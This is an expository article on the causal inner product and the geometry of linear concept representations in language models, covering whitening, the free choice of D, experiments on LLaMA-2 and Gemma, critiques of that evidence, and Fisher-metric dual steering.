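The vector Mγ_W meets the two conditions for a steering direction. Its dot product with γ_W is positive because M is positive definite, and its dot product with γ_Z is zero because M makes separable concepts orthogonal. The theorem also assumes that there are d − 1 concepts, each separable from W, whose unembedding directions together with γ_W form a basis of the d-dimensional space. Under that assumption, only one direction can meet both conditions, so Mγ_W must be the steering direction.

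An inner product on activations turns steering vectors into probes. Park and colleagues define theirs on unembedding differences, which already act as probes, so its matrix M turns probes into steering vectors. The matching inner product on activations has the matrix M⁻¹, and it gives two steering vectors the same angle that M gives the corresponding probes.

In the running example, the earlier matrix M, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), makes u and v orthogonal. Multiplying gives Mu = (1, −1) and Mv = (0, 1), the same steering directions as before.

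In some coordinates, a concept's probe and its steering vector are the same array, so no conversion between them is needed. The matrix A from the earlier examples gives such coordinates. It sends the unembedding differences u and v to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A⁻ᵀ sends their steering vectors, (1, −1) and (0, 1), to the same two arrays. In these coordinates, the ordinary dot product is the causal inner product. Park and colleagues call this the unification of the two representations.

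### From concepts to a covariance matrix

In principle, one could find M by collecting unembedding directions for many concepts and solving for an inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible. The model they studied, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, has 4,096 dimensions, so this method would require thousands of concepts, and estimating even one direction is difficult.

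The choice of inner product relies on a statistical assumption about a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that the token is French should help little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, the assumption is that s_Wᵀγ and s_Zᵀγ are independent whenever W and Z are separable, where γ is the token's unembedding vector. The proof only requires these two values to be uncorrelated.

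To see how a covariance matrix comes out of this, suppose there are d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under M and call the results g₁, …, g_d. We can write every token's vector as the vocabulary mean plus a combination of these directions:

$$\gamma = \bar\gamma + c_1 g_1 + \dots + c_d g_d$$

The coefficient c_i is what the steering vector Mg_i reads off γ − γ̄, so the assumption makes the coefficients uncorrelated with each other. The covariance of the unembedding vectors is then

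$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = G D^{-1} G^\top$$

where G has the g_i as its columns and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries are one divided by the variances of the coefficients. The scaling to length 1 gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. If D is the identity, the two expressions agree, and

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

A vocabulary of four words shows this at work. Put "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1), so that u changes the gender and v changes the language. With equal weights, the covariance is one quarter of

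$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factor of one quarter affects no angle, so we can take Cov(γ) to be the matrix itself. Its inverse is the M above.

Park and colleagues also checked the assumption on LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. The readings for gender and English-to-French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb forms, which are not separable, were correlated. But they had computed the steering vectors as Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. For such vectors the covariance of the two readings is

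$$\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_Z = \gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_Z$$

which is the causal inner product of the two concepts. The check therefore repeats the test of orthogonality in another form. An independent check would need steering vectors obtained from pairs of contexts, and Park and colleagues note that suitable contexts are hard to find.

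### How much freedom is left

An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, the entries on and above the diagonal of M. Making d directions mutually orthogonal imposes one equation for each pair, or d(d − 1)/2 in total. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,386,560 equations for 8,390,656 parameters, so 4,096 parameters remain, one for each concept. They correspond to the lengths of the concept directions, which can change without affecting orthogonality.

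The diagonal matrix D holds these remaining parameters. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D, and they use the identity in their experiments. The theorem still excludes most inner products. The Euclidean inner product, for example, is causal only if the unembedding directions of separable concepts are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, and u and v are not.

Setting D to the identity gives every coefficient c_i a variance of 1, so the unit of length for each concept is one standard deviation of the vocabulary along that concept. This is a reasonable convention, like reporting heights and weights in standard deviations, but it doesn't follow from causal separability. Its practical advantage is that we can compute M from the covariance alone. Unless D is a multiple of the identity, we also need to know the concept directions in G, which we were using the covariance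 to avoid finding.

To see what D affects, keep the same vocabulary but use u as the unit of gender and 2v as the unit of language. Then G has the columns u and 2v, D has the diagonal entries 1 and 4, and

$$M = (GG^\top)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Quantity | D = diag(1, 1) | D = diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of u | 1 | 1 |
| Length of v | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between u and v | 0 | 0 |
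| Steering direction for gender | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Steering direction for language | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between u and v − u | −0.71 | −0.89 |

The vector v − u is the step from "queen" to "roi", which changes both gender and language. Its angle with the gender direction goes from 135 to about 153 degrees, although both inner products are causal and fit the same vocabulary. In general, if |u| and |v| are the lengths under M, the cosine is

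$$-\frac{|u|}{\sqrt{|u|^2+|v|^2}}$$

so a suitable D can give it any value strictly between −1 and 0.

Projection depends less on D. If the direction being removed belongs to one of the d concepts, D does not affect the result. Changing D only rescales Mγ_W, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the multiple of γ_W that we subtract. If we remove a mixed direction, the result can depend on D. For example, projecting v − u out of u leaves (1, 0.5) when D is the identity and (1, 0.8) in the other case.

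Many of the concepts researchers want to compare are not separable. For example, the steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accept" to "accepted" are not separable because a verb can't take both endings. The definition of a causal inner product doesn't require any particular angle between the directions for such concepts, so a cosine of 0.3 between them would reflect the choice of D as well as the model.

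The theory leaves D free because it describes only directions, which have no length. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) adds lengths for features such as "is an animal". It proves that if such a feature has a perfect linear representation, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same dot product with it. That common value becomes the length of the feature's vector. Lengths make it possible to subtract one feature from another, for instance to get the direction from mammal to bird, and to check which differences are orthogonal. The paper makes its estimates after the transformation with D set to the identity, so the choice of D, which made no difference to steering directions, now affects the results.

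Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, also starts from the shared space. Xiong represents an attribute such as "can fly" by a direction and a threshold, and a concept such as "bird" by the region where all its attributes hold. To compare concepts, Xiong computes how strongly each one projects onto every attribute and rescales the list of results to length 1. Because this list combines different attributes, they need a common scale, which separability alone doesn't provide.

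### What the list of concepts determines

The steering directions in the table are the same for both choices of D. This holds in general, and it follows from Park and colleagues' lemma about the two conditions on s_W, although they use the lemma for a different purpose. Suppose we have chosen d mutually separable concepts with linearly independent unembedding directions. The steering direction for a concept W must give zero when paired with the other d − 1 unembedding directions, which restricts it to a line, and a positive number when paired with γ_W, which determines its sign. The steering directions are therefore the columns of G⁻ᵀ, up to positive scaling, and calculating them doesn't require an inner product.

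So once the list of concepts is fixed, the inner product has no further effect on the steering directions, but a different list can change them. Suppose we replace language with capitalisation, and the step from "king" to "King" is (0, 1). The steering direction for gender must now give zero on (0, 1), so it changes from (1, −1) to (1, 0), while the probe for gender is still u.

If language and capitalisation are both on the list, the steering direction for gender must have zero dot product with both (1, 1) and (0, 1), and only the zero vector satisfies this. So two dimensions can represent at most two mutually separable concepts. Likewise, a model with d dimensions can't have a causal inner product if it represents more than d mutually separable concepts by exact directions, because at most d nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

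For LLaMA-2, the derivation therefore needs exactly 4,096 such concepts. Park and colleagues examined 27, several of which are not separable from each other. Nobody has listed all 4,096, and it isn't obvious that such a set exists. Cov(γ)⁻¹ can be computed for any model whose unembedding vectors vary in every dimension, so being able to compute it doesn't show that the set exists.

### What the list of words determines

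The covariance form does solve the problem that motivated it. When the unembedding vectors change from γ to Aγ + β, as in the earlier argument about the softmax, the covariance becomes A Cov(γ)Aᵀ. For two unembedding differences x and y,

$$(Ax)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1}(Ay) = x^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}y$$

so every length and angle stays the same.

With the example's A, the new covariance is the identity matrix. A change of coordinates that does this is called whitening. Measuring angles with Cov(γ)⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. Park and colleagues (2024) whiten by subtracting the vocabulary mean and multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). Yao and colleagues point out that one has to check an analysis with several stages as a whole, because a stage that depends on the coordinates can be harmless in combination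 with another. Their example is cosines after centring, which no longer depend on the origin. Whitening followed by a cosine is a stronger case, because no invertible linear map or shift changes the result.

The covariance depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains and how much weight each one gets. In the four-word example, suppose the tokeniser stores four variants of "king" and four of "reine", all with nearly the same vectors as the originals, but only one "queen" and one "roi". In a uniform draw from these ten tokens, a French token is usually female and an English one usually male, so the coefficients for gender and language have a correlation of 0.6. Under the inverse of the new covariance, the cosine between u and v is −0.6 instead of 0, although the two vectors have not changed and gender and language are as separable as before.

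Real vocabularies contain many such accidents because they are built to encode text compactly. LLaMA-2's tokeniser splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. The French words "bas" and "est" have tokens, but these are also pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary". Park and colleagues leave out word pairs that the tokeniser splits, and say that they can't correct for tokens with several uses, which add a lot of noise. The covariance also gives word pieces the same weight as whole words. Gemma has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as LLaMA-2, so "a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary" means something different for the two models.

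One could instead weight tokens by how often they occur in text. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Zipfian Whitening* for static word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word regardless of context. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 6% of all words and "isotropy" about 0.000003%, yet ordinary whitening counts them equally. On STS-B, a benchmark of sentence similarity, GloVe embeddings scored 46.17 without whitening, 52.21 with uniform whitening and 66.92 with whitening weighted by frequency. Word2vec embeddings scored 56.03 with uniform whitening and 66.50 with the weighted version. The scores also depend on which text the frequencies come from, and were better with the evaluation data than with a general corpus.

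A language model also has one unembedding vector per vocabulary item, so the argument has some force there. But a good score for sentence similarity doesn't show that separable concepts are orthogonal, and Park and colleagues have a reason to draw words uniformly, since separable concepts may well be correlated in running text for reasons unrelated to meaning. If "king" and "reine" each made up 40% of the words in some text, and "queen" and "roi" 10% each, weighting by frequency would give the same cosine of −0.6 that the duplicate tokens gave. Uniform weights avoid this kind of correlation, while frequency weights avoid the problem with duplicates, because splitting a word into several tokens also splits its frequency among them. Causal separability doesn't determine which weighting to use, because it concerns which words are possible, not how often they occur or how many tokens a vocabulary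 gives them.

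## What do experiments with the causal inner product show?

Real models are unlikely to meet the assumptions behind the inner product Cov(γ)⁻¹ exactly, so experiments are needed to test whether it is still useful. Park and colleagues ran the first ones on LLaMA-2 7B. Their evidence that many concepts have a direction has held up well, but their evidence from orthogonality is weaker because whitening makes almost any two unrelated directions nearly orthogonal in a space with this many dimensions.

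### Directions, probes and steering in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues studied 27 concepts, each with its own set of word pairs. The sets ranged from 4 pairs for pronoun to possessive (such as "he" and "his") to 63 for singular to plural. Most of the concepts were changes of grammar or meaning from a standard collection of word analogies. Four were changes of language, and one was the change from a common word to a rarer synonym.

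To check whether a concept has a direction, they held out one of its word pairs, averaged the unembedding differences of the others, and measured how far the held-out difference pointed along that average. They compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. Holding out the pair matters because an average tends to point partly along each vector in it, even if the vectors are random. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs lined up with the average much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats". This isn't very surprising, since the relation between a thing and its part varies much more than the relation between a noun and its plural.

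They then used the French-to-Spanish direction as a probe on 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The readings were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, as the theory predicts, while the male-to-female direction didn't separate the two languages. Applying a probe requires no inner product, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Steering depends on the inner product here, because Park and colleagues used Cov(γ)⁻¹ to turn the gender direction into a steering vector s. They added αs to the final activations of 15 sentence openings that the model would have continued with "king". As α rose from 0 to 0.4, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" increased, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. The steering vector for capitalisation instead increased the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" about the same, and the one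 for French to Spanish changed neither. For the opening "Long live the", "Queen" became more likely than "king" at α = 0.1. By 0.3, the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" was no longer among them. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman" rather than "queen".

Adding αs changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same amount for every opening, so the 15 openings provide less evidence than they seem to. The change for "King" against "king" is α times the causal inner product between the gender direction and the step from "king" to "King". The lack of a side effect on capitalisation is therefore another instance of orthogonality, and any doubts about orthogonality as evidence apply to it too. The rise of "lady" and "woman" is more informative, because it shows that the vector promotes female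 words in general.

### Comparison with the Euclidean inner product

Park and colleagues also calculated the causal inner product for every pair of the 27 directions. Most values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks, mainly among the ten verb concepts and among the four language pairs.

Some of this block pattern would appear even if the word vectors were random, because the lists share words. The steps from "adding" to "adds" and from "adding" to "added" both subtract the vector for "adding". If the three word vectors have equal lengths and are orthogonal, the cosine between the two steps is 0.5. Under the same assumptions, the steps from English to French and from French to German would have a cosine of −0.5 if both lists contained the same French words.

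Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French to Spanish. Shared words don't explain this, but Park and colleagues suggest that spelling conventions do, and their examples support this. Going from "April" to "avril" or from "ami" to "Freund" changes the capitalisation as well as the language, while "année" and "año" both start with a lowercase letter. The inner product therefore detected a real difference in capitalisation within the word pairs, which were meant to differ only in language.

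In an appendix, Park and colleagues repeated the calculation with the Euclidean inner product. For LLaMA-2 the results differed only slightly, since most separable concepts were already nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product. They found this surprising and suggest that initialisation or training favours unembedding vectors with similar variance in every direction. If the variance were exactly equal in every direction, the two inner products would give the same angles. The causal inner product still did better in some cases. The direction from common to rare words had a high Euclidean inner product with many separable concepts and a much lower causal one. The English-to-French direction had little Euclidean overlap with the other language pairs, but under the causal inner product it overlapped with the two that involve French.

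For Gemma-2B, they report a much larger difference. The Euclidean inner product didn't reflect the relations between the concepts at all, whereas the causal inner product still did. For both models, they compare the inner products only with heatmaps and give no summary statistic, so we can't quantify the causal inner product's advantage.

Euclidean angles were less informative in Gemma, even though its architecture constrains them more. Gemma uses the same vectors as input embeddings and unembedding vectors, which limits how far one can change the final angles without changing the outputs. Park and colleagues suspect that sharing the vectors also gives the origin of the space a meaning. A shifted origin can't fully explain the result, though, because concept directions are differences between vectors, and a shift common to all the vectors cancels.

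### Why unrelated directions look orthogonal

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In LLaMA-2, with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the mean absolute cosine is about 0.012, so two random directions would look orthogonal on a heatmap.

This calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, which the vectors in a trained model usually aren't. If S is their covariance matrix, the typical squared cosine between two unrelated vectors is roughly

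$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)}{(\operatorname{tr} S)^2}$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose one direction accounts for 10% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly. The typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions is then about 0.1 instead of 0.016. The ratio reaches its minimum, 1/d, when S is a multiple of the identity, and whitening produces exactly that. By this measure, Cov(γ)⁻¹ brings unrelated word differences closer to orthogonality than any other inner product, whether or not the concepts are causally separable.

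The near-zero values in Gemma are therefore partly what we should expect from any unrelated word lists. A more demanding test would compare them with values from random lists of the same sizes, and check how well each inner product distinguishes separable concepts from inseparable ones.

### Animals, mammals and birds

In their paper on hierarchical concepts, Park and colleagues make a more specific prediction. Making animal words more likely shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the step from "mammal" to "bird". It should also be orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal". If p is the vector of the parent category and c that of the child, the second condition is

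$$p^\top(c - p) = 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p^\top c = p^\top p$$

In the theory, the vector for "mammal" must be the vector for "animal" plus a component orthogonal to it, so the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not themselves orthogonal. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, forms a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions) with one alternative at each corner.

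They tested this on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. After whitening the unembedding vectors, they estimated a vector for each category using a form of linear discriminant analysis. They fitted each vector on 70% of the category's words and tested it on the remaining 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, the held-out noun members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the average for held-out members dropped to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

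They also added the unit vector for a contrast between two parent categories and recorded how the log-odds changed, on average, for word pairs from the parent categories and from two child categories:

| Contrast added | Change for parent pairs (± standard deviation) | Child contrast | Change for child pairs (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
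| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The parent contrasts changed a lot, while the child contrasts barely changed on average, but the standard deviations show that individual child pairs did change. A shift of 1.22 multiplies the odds of a particular reptile word against a particular mammal word by about 3.4. The child results are close to what an arbitrary vector would produce. Whitened tokens have a variance of 1 along every direction, so adding any unit vector to the activation changes the log-odds of two random tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

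### Feelings and nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on word lists that should not have produced the same geometry. One set contained words for six emotions, including joy and sadness. Another had five categories of around a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The joy words were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories also looked orthogonal and formed simplices. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports the same findings for both sets. Golechha and colleagues then replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones and still found orthogonality and simplices.

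They explain the orthogonality by the high dimension and the whitening. In a space with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal, and then any made-up hierarchy satisfies the predictions. Their example has six tokens, a to f. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". After whitening, we can write the tokens as the six coordinate axes, so the vectors for the two categories are

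$$p = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,1,1,0,0,0), \qquad c = (1,0,0,0,0,0)$$

Both pᵀc and pᵀp equal 1/3, so p is orthogonal to c − p, even though neither category is meaningful. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues argue that most will still be nearly orthogonal.

The simplices are even easier to explain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. A commenter on the post also doubted that the two-dimensional plots could have looked any different. The mammal words are used to estimate both the animal and mammal directions, so they are bound to score high on both.

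This criticism doesn't affect the French–Spanish probe or the finding that held-out word pairs share a direction, since random vectors would fail both tests. It also doesn't affect the rise of "queen" over "king". But it weakens the heatmaps, the simplices and the absence of side effects as evidence that Cov(γ)⁻¹ captures causal separability, because much of each result would appear without any such structure.

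### The reply and the new controls

Kiho Park, the first author of both original papers, agreed that the experiments had lacked baselines and added several in a revised version. He also pointed out that the emotion plot used directions for sadness and for all emotions, but none estimated for joy. When he estimated directions for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists, the cosine between them was 0.2246, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions in Gemma. The positive value fits the theory, in which sadness and joy share the vector for emotion even though they are opposites.

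One can steer both ways between opposites by using the difference between their vectors, although Golechha and colleagues object that this is impossible under an inner product that makes opposites look orthogonal. By Park's figures, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference from joy to sadness is 0.6818, so subtracting that difference from an activation lowers the scores of sadness words on average.

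The first new baseline replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between p and c − p was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain their result. If p and c are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71, because c − p contains −p. So if the vectors were merely all nearly orthogonal to each other, the cosine would not be near zero as predicted.

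The other baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. Each category then held unrelated words, but its parent still contained all of them, as in the blegg example, and the predicted orthogonality remained. Park and colleagues conclude that overlapping word lists alone can produce this orthogonality. To remove the effect, they estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The cosine then stayed near zero with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

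We can see roughly where −0.2 comes from in a simplified case. Suppose all tokens are orthogonal and each category's vector is the average of its sampled words. About 30% of the child's sample is then missing from the parent's, and if the parent has r times as many words as the child, the cosine is

$$-\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{r - 0.4}}$$

This gives −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. The real vectors stay near zero only if the animal vector gives about the same reading on mammal words outside its sample as on those inside it. The test on held-out words had already shown that it does. So the orthogonality is real but adds little to the finding that category vectors generalise to new words.

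Categories with the same parent provide stronger evidence. The theory predicts that "mammal" and "bird" have similar vectors because both contain the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues found such similarities across the WordNet noun hierarchy, and shuffling the words removed them. Whitening and shared words can't explain this result, because whitening pushes unrelated vectors apart and these categories mostly have no words in common. However, shuffling tests whether the vectors carry meaning, not whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the right way to compare them. Another inner product might show the same similarities.

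### Languages and later work on hierarchies

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the method to four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They estimated directions for all 28 language pairs and, as in the original study, compared held-out word pairs with random ones. Most language pairs showed a shared direction, though it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

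Most pairs of directions without a language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce this, so they interpret only the exceptions, which they say follow known relationships between languages. This is a better use of the heatmap, but shared words can still affect these results too. Two contrasts that both involve French can overlap because their lists contain the same French words, and a comparison with random word pairs doesn't control for that. This problem doesn't affect the link they found between German and capitalisation, or their finding that the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French from Spanish passages.

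They also report that the languages in each family form a simplex roughly orthogonal to the family's direction. This result is weak evidence for a hierarchy, because they used no shuffled control and Golechha and colleagues obtained simplices from nonsense words. Their steering vectors shifted log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the models' generated text.

The hierarchical geometry may also have a simpler source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near each other. The paper predicts that the first principal components of word vectors separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. It reports this pattern in language models and in word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, and concludes that the pattern doesn't require exactly orthogonal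 concept directions.

All the tests of Cov(γ)⁻¹ described here use the last layer and concepts that single tokens can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this restriction excludes relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, and studies them in the middle layers with a different method. Golechha and colleagues raise the same difficulty for "sycophancy" and "truthfulness", which have no obvious word pairs for estimating a direction.

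## Can the model's output probabilities supply the inner product?

The vocabulary covariance gives every token equal weight, including thousands that the model would never predict in a given context. An alternative is to measure the distance between two activations by how much the next-token probabilities they produce differ. In their 2026 paper on softmax geometry, Park and colleagues argue that this measure gives the natural geometry for final activations because it reflects how the model uses them.

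### The Fisher metric of a softmax

The usual measure of how far a prediction Q is from a prediction P is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the predictions are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

For a softmax, the log-probability of token y is hᵀγ_y − ψ(h), where ψ(h) is the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the sum of exp(hᵀγ_y) over all tokens. Its gradient is the expected unembedding vector under the current prediction:

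$$\nabla\psi(h) = \sum_y P(y\mid h)\,\gamma_y = \phi(h)$$

Each probability changes at the rate P(y | h)(γ_y − φ(h)), so differentiating again gives a covariance:

$$\nabla^2\psi(h) = \sum_y P(y\mid h)\,(\gamma_y-\phi(h))(\gamma_y-\phi(h))^\top = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid h)$$

Now move the activation from h to h + δ. Substituting the log-probabilities into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_h\,\|\,P_{h+\delta}) = \psi(h+\delta)-\psi(h)-\phi(h)^\top\delta \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(h)\,\delta$$

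with F(h) = Cov(γ | h). The exact expression in the middle is the gap between ψ and its tangent at h, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. The matrix F(h) is the Fisher information metric.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the squared length δᵀF(h)δ is the variance of the score changes δᵀγ_y under the model's current predicted distribution. A displacement that raises all scores equally therefore has length zero, as it should, because such a shift leaves the softmax output unchanged. As with the vocabulary covariance, linear changes of coordinates don't affect the length.

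But the length does depend on the context. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, and a displacement doubles the odds of one against the other. The displacement's squared length is 0.12 if each token has a probability of 50%, and 0.005 if one of them has 99%.

### The causal inner product as a special case

If the prediction is uniform, every token has the same weight, and F(h) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary, Cov(γ). F(h) defines an inner product on activations, and the matching inner product on unembedding differences uses the inverse matrix, Cov(γ)⁻¹. This is the causal inner product with D equal to the identity. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing D, but setting it to the identity is equivalent to using F(h) at a uniform prediction.

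A uniform prediction is an odd place to measure the inner product. If the unembedding vectors vary in every dimension, only the zero activation produces a uniform prediction. A model with RMSNorm never reaches zero, because RMSNorm rescales activations to a fixed length before applying its gains.

The four-word vocabulary shows what happens elsewhere. Each of its words is "king", plus u if the word is female, plus v if it is French. The scores add up in the same way, so gender and language are independent in every prediction the model can make. If p is the probability of a female word and r that of a French one, then

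$$F(h) = p(1-p)\,uu^\top + r(1-r)\,vv^\top$$

The inverse of this matrix makes u and v orthogonal in every context, with lengths 1/√(p(1−p)) and 1/√(r(1−r)), so it is always a causal inner product. The model's predictions supply the value of D, and only D changes with context. When p and r are both 1/2, u and v both have length 2. When the probability of French rises to 90%, the length of v rises to 3.3, and the cosine between u and v − u goes from −0.71 to −0.51.

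Real vocabularies aren't this regular. If "reine" is missing, say because the tokeniser splits it, the cosine between u and v is 0.5 when the prediction is uniform and 0.11 when "king" has a probability of 80% and the other two words have 10% each. So the context can also affect which concepts look orthogonal.

### Two ways to interpolate

The map φ takes an activation h to its expected unembedding vector. If the unembedding vectors vary in every direction, no two activations have the same φ(h), so we can describe a prediction by either h or φ(h). A straight line in one description is usually curved in the other.

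Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.81, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.18, and another context swaps the two cities. Averaging the activations averages the log-probabilities, up to normalisation:

| Midpoint of | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations h | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| The expected vectors φ(h) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The midpoint of two contexts' activations favours outputs that are likely in both contexts, like a logical AND, while the midpoint in φ keeps outputs that are likely in either, like an OR. Park and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images, the activation halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did.

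They describe interpolation in φ as a mixture of the two predictions. This is exactly true in the example, but in general interpolation only gives the softmax prediction with the same expected vector as the mixture. The model can't produce most mixtures because it has far fewer dimensions than tokens.

### Dual steering

The same two descriptions give two ways to steer. Adding a probe β to an activation commits the type error described at the start, because β belongs to the dual space. But φ(h) is an average of unembedding vectors, so it belongs to the dual space too. Park and colleagues therefore propose dual steering, which adds the probe there:

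$$\phi(h_t) = \phi(h_0) + t\beta$$

A small step Δh changes φ by F(h)Δh, so to move φ along β, Δh must be proportional to F(h)⁻¹β. This is the general method for turning a probe into a vector, with the Fisher metric as the inner product.

They prove that the method finds the activation whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(P_{h₀} ‖ P_h), among all activations with the target probe reading, βᵀh = c. The gradient of this divergence is φ(h) − φ(h₀). At a minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that leaves the reading unchanged, so it is a multiple of β.

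The table shows the difference this makes in the earlier example, where "king", "queen" and "throne" each start with probability one third. It compares three ways to make "queen" four times as likely as "king".

| Rule | king | queen | throne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the odds of "throne" against "king" | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Minimise KL(original ‖ steered): dual steering | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.333 |
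| Minimise KL(steered ‖ original) | 0.125 | 0.498 | 0.377 |

Dual steering moves probability from "king" to "queen" without changing the probability of "throne". The steering vector from the causal inner product again gives the top row.

The claim that dual steering protects everything else in this way requires three assumptions. First, a minimum must exist, which isn't guaranteed because φ(h) can't leave the region spanned by the unembedding vectors. Second, the probe must determine the concept's probability exactly for every activation. Third, the prediction must be "concept-factorisable", meaning all word pairs for the concept have the same odds. If "mother" is twice as likely as "father", for example, then "aunt" must be twice as likely as "uncle". Under these assumptions, the total KL divergence splits into a part for the concept, which the target probe reading fixes, and a part for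 everything else, so minimising the total minimises the second part.

Park and colleagues found that the probe assumption fails somewhat in practice. At the same probe reading, steered activations usually showed less of the concept than activations from natural contexts.

The equation F(h)Δh = β can also lack a solution. If a model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", F(h) covers only the direction between those two words, and the probe for gender, β, lies outside it. Park and colleagues solve (F(h) + αI)Δh = β instead, with α = 0.005. This multiplies the part of β that F(h) doesn't cover by 200, so the step is at first almost the Euclidean one. They report that this spreads the prediction over more words, after which F(h) begins to cover the probe. The method therefore relies on the Euclidean metric where the model is most confident.

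Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured how much this can matter by applying linear coordinate changes to the final activations of Pythia-410M on 12 prompts and recomputing the regularised direction. When the matrix I was transformed along with the coordinates, the direction stayed the same to within 10⁻¹². Using an identity matrix in the new coordinates instead gave a median error 1.23 times the size of the original direction. The architecture permits such changes at the final activation. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the permitted changes can alter only the overall strength of αI, but αI is still a choice.

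### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

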